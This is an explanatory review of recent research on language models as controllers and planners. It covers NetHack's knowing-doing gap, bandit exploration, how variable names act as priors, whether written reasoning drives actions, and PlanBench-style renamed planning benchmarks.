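Language models can sometimes work out what unnamed actions do when the evidence is in symbols instead of pictures. In a test from *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a model received sequences of actions and resulting observations from three small grid worlds, without names, descriptions or rewards. It correctly identified what each action did in every run, although it often mistook the marker showing the agent's position for part of the scenery. The sequences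 came from existing demonstrations, whereas Gemini had to choose its own trials and interpret images.

Robots can learn a great deal by experiment when they start with documented controls. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a budget of practice episodes in which to write and revise robot programs, mostly without demonstrations of the actions. Its programs beat the best earlier systems by an average of 37.4 percentage points across five sets of simulated tasks. The agent had distance and force measurements, and its commands were documented, so it only had to discover how to use them for each task.

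### Commands given as numbers

In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues had several models control a simulated arm by writing seven numbers for each gripper movement instead of choosing named moves. Even with new images after every movement, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove.

Explaining the numbers can help a lot. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, write a direction, a distance, a rotation and a gripper opening at each step. Their prompt explained the gripper's three axes. Software also drew the axes as coloured arrows on the wrist camera's image and supplied the distance to the nearest surface ahead. Qwen succeeded in 79.4% of attempts at six simple tasks on a real robot.

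Removing either the drawn axes or the distance reading reduced success to zero. A written explanation was therefore not enough unless the model could relate it to the picture. Show-Harness's explanations avoid this problem because they refer to places in the picture, such as the left edge. When Yi and colleagues turned off reasoning before the answer, success fell to 11.7%. Such reasoning mattered far less in Show-Harness.

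The strongest recent results also come from having the model write numbers. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write target positions for the gripper, which software converted into joint angles. The system completed 83.3% of RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system. On a real robot, it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. Astra could also revise movements proposed by a model trained on robot data. On a subset of 20 tasks, its success rate was 90.0% without these proposals and 96.7% with them.

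Wu and colleagues also tested changes to their system on this subset. In an early version, success fell from 43.3% to 20.0% when Astra had to produce the joint angles without software to calculate them. Adding 12 written reminders based on past failures did not help, but sharper images raised success from 65.0% to 83.3%. When Astra had to estimate the positions of objects directly, it was wrong by 9 cm on average, even with the sharpest images. In failed grasps, the gripper was a similar distance from its target, 11 cm on average. Astra's main difficulty was thus similar to the most common cause of GPT-4's failures in 2023, putting the gripper in the wrong place.

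## NetHack and the gap between stating a rule and following it

In the robot experiments, models often failed because they lacked information, such as what a symbol did or exactly where an object was. A model can also fail when it has the information it needs. Some of the clearest examples come from NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters.

In NetHack, the player has to descend through about 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a player who dies has to start over. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of moves, and people need years to master the game. NetHack has a detailed online wiki, so a language model's training data probably includes a lot about the game. Researchers can ask a model about a rule in one conversation and then check whether it follows that rule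 in a game.

### Five questions about the game

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested seven language models of the time on NetHack, the hardest of its six games. Before each move, the model received a description of its surroundings, a map made of keyboard characters and a history of up to 16 observations. The prompt listed the commands with short tips but contained no examples of play.

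The questionnaire had five questions, including whether eating rotten food has any consequences (it can cause blindness, hallucinations or instant death) and what happens when the player climbs the stairs on the first level (the game ends at once). Paglieri and colleagues marked by hand whether each answer matched the wiki, whether the model recognised that players should avoid the behaviour, and whether the model avoided it in its own games. The table counts models by the last two marks and treats partial credit as recognition.

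| Behaviour | Recognised the danger | Faced the situation in play | Made the mistake | Made it despite recognising the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Eating too much | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaving by the first level's up stairs | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Making a monster invisible | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Praying to an angry god | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Paglieri and colleagues call the mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". It is clearest with rotten food, which all seven models recognised as dangerous and five ate anyway. Taking the stairs out of the dungeon is a weaker example, because four of the six models that did so had not recognised it as a mistake. Of the 15 mistakes in the table, nine came from models that had recognised the danger and six from models that had not, so ignorance explains a good part of the bad play.

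The questions were also rather easy to pass. In all five cases the right answer is that the behaviour is harmful, and asking about "any consequences" hints at this. A model that knew little about NetHack could do well just by advising caution. Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest Llama model got credit for concluding that players should avoid rotten food, although their explanations did not match the wiki. Some of the nine cases may therefore reflect cautious guesses rather than knowledge of the rule.

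### A bot with hand-written rules

Earlier in 2024, Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues had tried to make the game easier for GPT-4 (*Playing NetHack with LLMs*). Their agent, NetPlay, chose from ready-made skills such as exploring a level, walking to a room or picking up an object. Ordinary software carried out each skill and interrupted it when something important happened, such as a new monster appearing. GPT-4 then chose again.

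AutoAscend, a hand-written program that won a NetHack competition in 2021, still far outperformed NetPlay. AutoAscend follows a simple overall plan, staying on the first level until its character is fairly strong and then descending quickly. It also has many smaller rules for fighting, exploring and finding better equipment. NetPlay used AutoAscend's method of exploring because GPT-4 had trouble finding its way around, so better navigation can't account for the whole difference.

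NetPlay followed detailed instructions well and did worst when given a vague task, such as winning the game. GPT-4 could often carry out a good idea once someone put it in the prompt, but did not reliably come up with the idea itself during play.

### Scores in 2026

These results are now out of date. BALROG bases its NetHack scores on records of human games. For each dungeon level and each experience level (a measure of the character's strength), Paglieri and colleagues estimated how often players who reached it went on to win. An agent's score is the higher of the estimates for the dungeon level and experience level it reached. In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

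*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported far higher scores on the same measure. Its coding agent logs every observation and action and searches the log with programs it writes. The agent's best single game scored 25.7%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. When it played five games in a row from the same random seed and kept its log between them, its best game scored 40.8%.

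Those scores are from the best games, while o1-preview's is an average, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. A score of 40.8% also doesn't mean that the agent would win four games in ten, because an agent can hurry down the stairs and get the same credit as people who reach a deep level, who have usually built up a character that can survive there. Current agents still get much further than those of 2024, but the scores measure only play, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between what a model says and what it does has closed.

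Newer models can also play badly even when given the rules. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full rulebook of a card game, Earthborne Rangers, and had them play it up to 30 times. They scored far below an expert human's 20 out of 21 and did not improve with practice. However, a rulebook explains which moves are allowed, and the player must still work out which are good, so this is weaker evidence of a knowing-doing gap than a model eating food it has just called dangerous.

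### Why a model might break a rule it can state

One possible cause is that the model doesn't recall the rule when it matters. The questionnaire mentioned rotten food by name. In the game, the player often finds a dead monster with no label showing its age, and has to connect it with the rule unprompted. NetPlay's success with detailed instructions fits this explanation. But Paglieri and colleagues report that models' characters died from overeating even when the prompt advised against it, so reminders did not always help.

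The model may also have misread or forgotten the state of the game. With a limited history, it can lose track of when a monster died and so can't tell whether the meat is still fresh. Longer histories can also lead to errors. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on text adventure games and found that those with very long histories sometimes wrongly treated an item as already picked up. Fox and colleagues' log raised NetHack scores to as much as 2.2 times those of a similar agent without it, so forgetting had evidently held that agent back.

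Habit could be a third cause. As the history grew, the models in TextQuests became more likely to repeat earlier actions than to make a new plan. A model that has eaten several times without harm may simply eat again.

One death in a long NetHack game can involve all of these causes, so researchers have used much smaller tasks to separate them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to find a key, a door and a goal. The model received the whole map before every move, so it had nothing to remember. The paper describes three failures in which the model walked into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly reported that this direction was blocked.

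### Correct calculations and poor choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in a task where the right choice follows from a formula. The model faces several coloured buttons, each with an unknown average reward, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

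A standard solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each button *a* the value

UCB_a = x̄_a + c √(ln t / n_a)

and presses the button with the highest value. Here x̄_a is the button's average reward so far, n_a the number of times the player has pressed it, t the total number of presses, and c a constant that sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. UCB treats the bonus for an untried button as infinite, so it tries every button once before it repeats any.

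Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, write out the UCB method, calculate the values and then act on them in 64 games. The model calculated the right button in 87% of its decisions, but they report that it then pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it made a "greedy" choice, meaning the best of the buttons it had already tried.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, and the figure's layout suggests that 58% and 21% may be shares of all decisions. If so, the model pressed the right button after about 24% of its correct calculations (21/87). On either reading, it usually worked out the right answer and then did something else.

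Under Schmied and colleagues' definition, a greedy choice can differ from the right one only when the right button is one the model has never pressed. For example, if the model has tried six of ten buttons and the best of them pays 0.5 on average, UCB requires one of the four untried buttons, but Gemma would often press the best one it had already tried. In games with ten buttons, Gemma tried only about 65% of them on average. When Schmied and colleagues had every button tried at the start, it came close to UCB's performance. Its main weakness was therefore trying too few new options, and it could use the evidence well once it had it.

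Smaller models had different problems. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when the reward was low. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three buttons on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of decisions and chose the right button in 41.6% of those. For a model this weak, making wrong calculations was a bigger problem than failing to act on correct ones.

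### What counts as knowing

Some researchers measure what a model knows from its internal activity instead of its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 and doctors' descriptions of medical cases. A simple classifier trained on that activity gave a hazardous case a higher score than a safe one 98.2% of the time, but the model's answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards.

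The two figures measure different things, so the difference of 53 percentage points has no clear meaning, although the paper describes it as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. The classifier also learned which patterns to look for from correctly labelled cases. Its success shows the information is present inside the model, but the model may have no way of using it when it writes an answer.

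Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, used a more direct test by putting the necessary facts into the prompt. Their agent manages a few computer files, some of them locked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked file. Occasionally, it receives a message that the lock on a particular file has changed. The message doesn't include the new setting, so the agent has to work it out from the history.

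They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, at most 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. Without reasoning, 22.8% did. Avoiding most of these violations did not require remembering any changes. Of the 112 that involved log files, 106 targeted files that the history listed as locked and whose lock had not changed since.

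At 400 saved decision points, Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the models an accurate table of every lock just before the command. For Qwen3-8B, the share of attempts that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when the model wrote its own reasoning. It also attempted more moves with the table, so the number of violations rose from 21 to 32. Forgetting can't explain these errors, because the correct setting was in the prompt. The model seems to have needed the reasoning to conclude that it should leave a locked file alone.

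### Does the written reasoning determine the action?

A model could choose an action first and then write reasoning to fit it. Okcu and colleagues tested for this by interrupting gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and making it choose a direction immediately. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual choice a probability of 0.35, slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions. By the final quarter, this had risen to 0.92, so the model had usually not chosen a direction before it began to reason.

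The model often decided well before it said so. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning explicitly stated the choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Timing alone can't show whether the text causes the action. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with pairs of histories that were identical except that a log file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. After the model wrote reasoning for each version, they inserted the reasoning from the unlocked version into the locked history and let the model give its next command. The model would move the file if its command depended on the reasoning, and leave it alone if the command depended on the history.

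The table shows in how many pairs the model moved the file.

| State of the file in the history | Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| Locked | Written for this history | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| Unlocked | Written for this history | 45 | 41 |

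With the inserted reasoning, the models moved the locked file in 38% and 39% of pairs. When the file really was unlocked, the same reasoning led to a move in only 45 and 41 pairs, and the models did something else next in the rest. The models therefore followed the reasoning almost as often when it was inserted as in its original setting. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

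When Mouseli and Moayedi edited just the statements about the lock in the model's own reasoning, its decision to move the file changed in only one pair. The model's action seems to follow the plan its reasoning reaches, and correcting a fact makes little difference if the plan stays the same.

This may help to explain the result with the coloured buttons. Schmied and colleagues counted Gemma's reasoning as correct if the values it calculated favoured the right button, whatever the text went on to recommend. Gemma could have calculated the values correctly, then argued for pressing the familiar button anyway, and pressed it. Its action would then have followed its plan, but the plan would not have followed from its calculation.

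The swap's effect varied more across models when the lock had changed once since the history stated its setting, so the model had to work out the current one. Qwen3-8B still followed the inserted reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own. The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, but the test could hardly have shown an effect, because the model's own reasoning seldom led it to move the file even when the file was unlocked (12 of 303 pairs).

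Okcu and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b's choices followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions. The experiments show that written reasoning can control what these models do next, even when it contradicts the evidence in their own history. All three models are small by current standards, and both tasks are simple. A larger model might ignore inserted text that contradicts the history.

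## How much a model learns from the names of variables

In the Show-Harness robot tests, Gemini almost always failed when it had neither names nor explanations for six movements, but the experiment covered only one model and two easy tasks. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what names contribute across five models and 20 scientific datasets in *Variable names provide priors*.

The model received a row of measurements and had to predict one more quantity, such as the solubility of a drug, the hardness of a 3D-printed part or the number of trips from a bike-share station in a day. Prediction is relevant to control because choosing an action well usually requires some idea of what it will do. It is also easier to study than control, since there is no scaffold to help the model and each answer has a known correct value.

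Control can sometimes succeed with less precise knowledge than prediction requires. A controller that uses only the fact that heating raises the temperature can adjust the heating at the next reading, even if it could not have predicted that reading.

### Scoring the predictions

Ma and colleagues scored the predictions with the coefficient of determination, R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

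Here y_i is a true value, ŷ_i is the prediction for it, and ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting ȳ every time scores 0, and predictions worse than that have a negative score.

Suppose the true values are 10, 20 and 30. Their average is 20, so the bottom of the fraction is 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. Predictions of 12, 19 and 27 have squared errors that add to 14, so R² is 1 − 14/200 = 0.93. Predictions of 40, 50 and 60 have the right order and spacing, but each is 30 too high. Their squared errors add to 2,700, so R² is 1 − 2,700/200 = −12.5.

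The table shows median scores across the datasets. The supervised methods, which learn from the numbers alone, are TabPFN, XGBoost and random forest, the best three of the seven that Ma and colleagues tried.

| Examples provided | Language models, correct names | Language models, no names | Supervised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.4 | – |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | −0.081 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 0.311 | 0.227 |
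| 25 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.762 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.846 |

With neither names nor examples, the models did not know what they were predicting, so −13.4 is roughly the score for blind guessing. Giving the models the correct names raised the score to −0.335, still too low for accurate prediction. Scale was not the only problem, since even the best possible rescaling would have raised the predictions' R² to only 0.107.

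With five examples and correct variable names, every language model beat all three supervised methods. Without the names, the language models did about as well as the supervised methods, so the names account for nearly all of the lead. With 100 examples, the lead had almost disappeared, with TabPFN scoring 0.908 and Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 0.907.

Giving models the variable names improved their scores roughly as much as doubling the number of examples. Models given names and five examples scored slightly higher than models given ten examples without names, and the pattern is similar further down the table.

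It is not very hard, though, to beat a supervised method that has only five examples. An engineer with so little data would probably start from a published formula, and Ma and colleagues did not test such formulas as baselines. The results show that the models have useful prior knowledge, but not how it compares with a specialist's.

The models also used the names without writing out any reasoning. Ma and colleagues turned reasoning off for the main experiment, then repeated the five-example tests with up to about 2,000 tokens of it. With correct names, reasoning improved the score in 49 of 100 combinations of model and dataset, about as many as expected by chance, and the runs cost about seven times as much. The reasoning traces contained many more technical terms when the prompt included names, but the better predictions evidently didn't depend on those terms.

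### Putting names on the wrong numbers

Meaningful words might help simply by making the model answer more like an expert in the field. To test this, Ma and colleagues kept the words meaningful but broke the connection between names and numbers in three ways. The table shows how much each version improved R² over prompts without names, using five examples.

| Version | Change | Gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
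| Correct names | None | 0.343 |
| Rescaled values | Each column multiplied by its own undisclosed factor | 0.234 |
| Shuffled names | The dataset's own names moved to the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| Names from another field | All names replaced, including the target's | −0.063 |

A model can infer a variable's plausible size and its effect from its name. "Beam depth" suggests perhaps a few hundred millimetres, and that a deeper beam bends less. Rescaling makes the expected sizes wrong but not the expected effects, and about two-thirds of the gain remained. Shuffling the names makes both wrong, because the model then applies its knowledge of depth to a column that holds something else. The small gain that remained after shuffling came almost entirely from the target's name, which was still correct.

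The models needed the correct name on each column. When the names were shuffled, technical vocabulary from the right field was not enough. An engineer who mislabels a controller's sensors could therefore lose most of the labels' benefit.

Variable names from another field reduced performance surprisingly little. A more detailed comparison found no reliable difference between prompts with these names and prompts without names. A model that relied fully on the wrong names would probably have done worse, so the models may have largely ignored names that did not fit the numbers.

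The main experiment may understate the value of meaningful words, because the prompts without column names still contained some. Nine datasets had entries that were words, such as "male" or "female". In a separate test on these datasets, Ma and colleagues replaced the entries with codes. Adding the column names then raised R² by 0.274, and restoring the original entries raised it by another 0.214.

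### Did the models remember the data?

A model could also use a dataset's name or column headings to recall rows it had seen in training. Six of the datasets came out after the training cutoffs of all five models, so memorised rows can't explain the results on them. With 100 examples, the language models scored between 0.761 and 0.902 on these six, and the three supervised methods scored between 0.828 and 0.851.

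Three of the six datasets contain records from June 2026, but they come from bike-share and bus services that have published such data for years, so a model might already know which stations or routes are busy. The other three contain laboratory measurements of printed plastic parts and of hydrogen absorbed by graphite. On those three, the language models scored between 0.762 and 0.930, and the supervised methods scored between 0.808 and 0.837.

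The scores without examples are also evidence against memorisation. A model that remembered the rows could have recalled the answers from the names and measurements alone, yet the median score was below zero on 16 of the 20 datasets. The models seem to have remembered how such quantities are generally related, which is domain knowledge rather than contamination.

### Weighing a name against the evidence

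In ordinary data the names and the examples agree, so one can't tell which of them a model is following. Ma and colleagues separated the two with 25 tasks based on textbook formulas. In one, the model predicts how far a beam bends under a load. The bending is proportional to

1 / (width × depth³)

In every example the beam's width equals its depth, so the examples fit just as well with the two names swapped. In the test beams, the width and depth differ. By the formula, a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep, so telling which beam is stiffer requires knowing which number is the depth.

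The models' predictions generally followed the variables' names. When Ma and colleagues swapped the names, the typical prediction reversed in all 25 tasks. When they gave both inputs neutral descriptions, the models' predictions favored neither one.

Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, calculated as if width were depth and depth were width. They compared the models' responses with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

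posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how probable two hypotheses are before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under the second. With several independent pieces of evidence, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece.

For Gemini 3 Flash, the typical prior probability that the names were right was 0.92, or odds of 11.5 to 1 (0.92/0.08). Each contradicting example divided the odds by about 1.52.

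| Contradicting examples | Odds that the names are right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 92% |
| 2 | 11.5 / 1.52² = 5.0 | 83% |
| 4 | 11.5 / 1.52⁴ = 2.2 | 68% |
| 6 | 11.5 / 1.52⁶ = 0.93 | 48% |
| 10 | 11.5 / 1.52¹⁰ = 0.17 | 15% |

It takes six examples to outweigh the prior. With the typical values for GPT-5.2 (a prior of 0.81 and a factor of 1.58), it would take four, and with those for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.90 and 1.35), it would take eight.

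To test the Bayesian account, Ma and colleagues gave the models 20 examples at a time. They estimated each model's prior and likelihood ratio from prompts in which at most five examples contradicted the names. They then used these estimates to forecast how strongly the names would still influence predictions when 8, 12, 16 or all 20 examples contradicted them. For four models, the correlation between forecasts and results was between 0.870 and 0.997. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was −0.799, and the model's predictions moved towards the examples much faster than forecast. A separate statistical test did not reject the Bayesian account for any model, though DeepSeek-V3.2 fitted it worst.

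The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because each uses only four points, and any two steadily falling curves will correlate well. Individual tasks also departed from the average pattern. In a task about soil strength, Claude Opus 4.5 kept to the roles that the variables' names implied even when all 20 examples contradicted them.

The models also changed their predictions far less than the evidence justified. The examples contained no random error, so someone who knew the beam formula could rule out the named roles after one contradicting example, unless they suspected a mistake in the data. The models' behaviour resembled Bayesian updating in its general shape, but they gave each contradicting example too little weight, with likelihood ratios between 1.07 and 1.58. A controller that updates this slowly could take a long time to detect that someone has connected two valves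 the wrong way round.

### Choosing the experiments

Ma and colleagues chose the examples for their models, but an agent in an unfamiliar system has to collect its own evidence. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 physics problems into simulations in which an agent sets the values of several variables, observes the result and tries to find the formula that connects them. The agent can run up to 100 experiments and check one proposed formula along the way.

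Chen and colleagues removed the prior information in steps. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of the problem | 66.0 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Descriptions and names of variables only | 49.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Names of variables only | 36.1 | 32.0 | 21.6 |
| Arbitrary names | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.4 |

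With the full description, an agent can in principle derive the formula without running any experiments, so the top row partly measures skill at physics problems. Results in the other rows depend more on experiments. In successful attempts, Gemini ran an average of 10.6 experiments with the full description and 20.6 with arbitrary names, while o4-mini's average rose from 7.2 to 20.1. The extra experiments made up for only part of the missing information. The two models solved problems with ten or more variables only when they had the full description.

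Removing the variable names made a fairly small difference to Gemini and o4-mini, which solved five and four fewer problems respectively. The description of the set-up had already been removed by then, and it had contained much more information than the names, which were often unexplained single letters, such as *m* for mass.

Models sometimes solved a problem only when they had less information. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use prior knowledge consistently. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, or a plausible description could have led the model towards the wrong formula. Recalling the correct principle would not mislead a model, because the true formulas all follow real physics, unlike those in tests with altered scientific laws. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at designing experiments.

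### Renaming the objects in a small world

Pinductor, the method introduced in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, deals more directly with control. A language model reads a task description and a few recorded episodes, then writes a program that simulates the world. Software compares the program's predictions with the recordings, and the language model revises the program. A separate planning program then uses the simulation to choose the agent's moves.

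The researchers tested Pinductor in five small grid worlds from a public collection called MiniGrid. Average rewards fell when they replaced the meaningful names of the worlds and objects with less informative labels. But in 48 of the 50 runs, the model's output still mentioned MiniGrid, so it had probably recognised the collection from other clues despite the new labels. Any test that renames familiar things can have this weakness, including those that use renamed planning problems.

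The performance of a rival method, POMDP Coder, fell less after the renaming, and in some worlds it was better with the abstract labels. POMDP Coder receives the true state of the world after each episode, whereas Pinductor has only the agent's partial observations. The researchers suggest that this extra evidence reduces the need for meaningful names, which fits the Bayesian account. But they note that the results vary enough that some of the pattern could be chance.

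Names mattered less when the prompt explained the task in other ways. The researchers built a block-stacking world and checked whether the model's first program matched its rules exactly. With the normal prompt, 18 of 50 programs did. Giving the classes in the code generic names had no detectable effect, as 11 of 20 programs still matched. When the researchers replaced the task description with a neutral sentence, 1 of 10 programs matched, but with so few attempts that drop could be chance.

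In the same world, a gripper moves along a row of three columns, and the recordings never show it trying to move past the end. If it tried, it might stay where it is, which is the real rule, or reappear at the other end. Both rules fit the recordings equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model must rely on its prior alone to choose between them.

Eight of ten runs started play with the correct rule and two with the wrong one. Under the wrong rule, the planner kept trying to use a shortcut that did not exist, so the agent earned nothing in the 11 test episodes played with it. The agent solved 18 of the 19 test episodes played with a correct program. Playing should have supplied the missing evidence, but neither of the two runs that started with the wrong rule corrected it. Three of the other eight switched to the wrong rule after their first episode, and only one of them switched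 back.

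## Planning problems with the meaningful names removed

In Ma and colleagues' datasets, the variable names provided information that a few rows of numbers could not. Planning researchers can write problems in which the names add no information, because the prompt already contains every rule. These problems are also simpler than control tasks because the model gets a complete description and writes the whole plan at once, without feedback.

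### A problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. The planner knows the full state, and the outcome of each action is certain. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal is true.

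The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | *x* is clear and on the table; hand is empty | Hand holds *x* | *x* is clear and on the table; hand is empty |
| Put down *x* | Hand holds *x* | *x* is clear and on the table; hand is empty | Hand holds *x* |
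| Stack *x* on *y* | Hand holds *x*; *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds *x*; *y* is clear |
| Unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds *x*; *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; hand is empty |

Suppose blocks A and C are on the table, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The hand can't pick up C while B is on it, so it has to unstack B first. It must then let go of B before it can pick up C. The rules allow it to stack B on A, but then A wouldn't be clear, so B should go on the table. The hand can now pick up C and stack it on A, which makes four actions.

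Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, introduced a benchmark that generates such problems, turns them into prompts and checks the answers with a validator, a program that tests whether a plan follows the rules and reaches the goal. PlanBench also contains versions with different names. Mystery Blocksworld uses misleading English words, and another version uses random strings. Here is the same four-step plan in all three vocabularies:

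| Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from C | Feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 |
| Put down B | Succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 |
| Pick up C | Attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| Stack C on A | Overcome c from a | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_0 |

The facts get new names too, so "B is on C" becomes "object b craves object c", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still lists every precondition and effect, whereas in the Show-Harness robot test Gemini had to find out by experiment what unexplained symbols did.

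### What renaming can prove

Drew McDermott introduced renamed planning problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing a particular domain (a family of problems with the same rules). A conventional planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so renaming doesn't change the plan it finds.

Renaming would not affect a solver that used only the structure of a problem. If a model solves fewer problems after renaming, and the difference is too large to be chance, it must have been using the names. It may have used them to recall a plan from its training data instead of planning, or it may still have planned, with the familiar words making a long list of rules easier to follow.

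If a model does equally well after renaming, that is even weaker evidence that it planned from the rules, because it may have recognised Blocksworld under its new names and recalled how to solve it.

### From GPT-4 to o1

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) ran the same test on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows how many problems each one solved. Fast Downward is a conventional planner.

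| Solver | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one worked example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4, no worked example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview, no worked example | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The often-cited scores of 26 and 12 come from prompts that included a solved example. In the zero-shot test, GPT-4 solved one of 1,200 renamed problems. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success with ordinary names probably came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning (which should be robust to name change)".

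Their results also suggest that presentation matters even when the names stay the same. GPT-4's zero-shot score with ordinary names fell from 210 to 106 when they wrote the problems in PDDL, the formal language that planners use. They also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 produced a valid plan. Those problems had ordinary names, so we don't know how many people would have succeeded with names like "feast" and "succumb".

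In the 2024 study, Valmeekam and colleagues tried to remove the reading difficulty by giving GPT-4 a translation key explaining, for example, that "Attack object a" means picking up block A from the table. Even with the key, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the misleading problems, compared with about a third of the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that unfamiliar vocabulary was not its only difficulty, although it still had to translate the problem, plan, and translate the answer back.

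Renaming can also cause failures unrelated to reading or planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no plans for Mystery Blocksworld because a safety filter blocked its answers as potentially dangerous. Words like "attack" and "pain" in the prompt presumably triggered the filter.

Neither pattern matching nor reasoning alone neatly explains the o1-preview results. The model solved 62% fewer problems with random strings than with the original names, so it failed the 2023 standard of robustness to name changes. But it still solved 224 problems with random strings, which it could not have associated with blocks. The random version also used a different prompt format, so the names may not explain the whole difference between 317 and 224.

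Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. It took an average of 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names and 111 seconds with random ones, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4.

### 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test, which they updated in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. These problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard problems, and some plans are longer than 1,000 steps.

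Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a short checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt and no tools. A validator checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with three conventional planners, which each had up to 30 minutes per problem. Earlier studies often used LAMA as a baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition.

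| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
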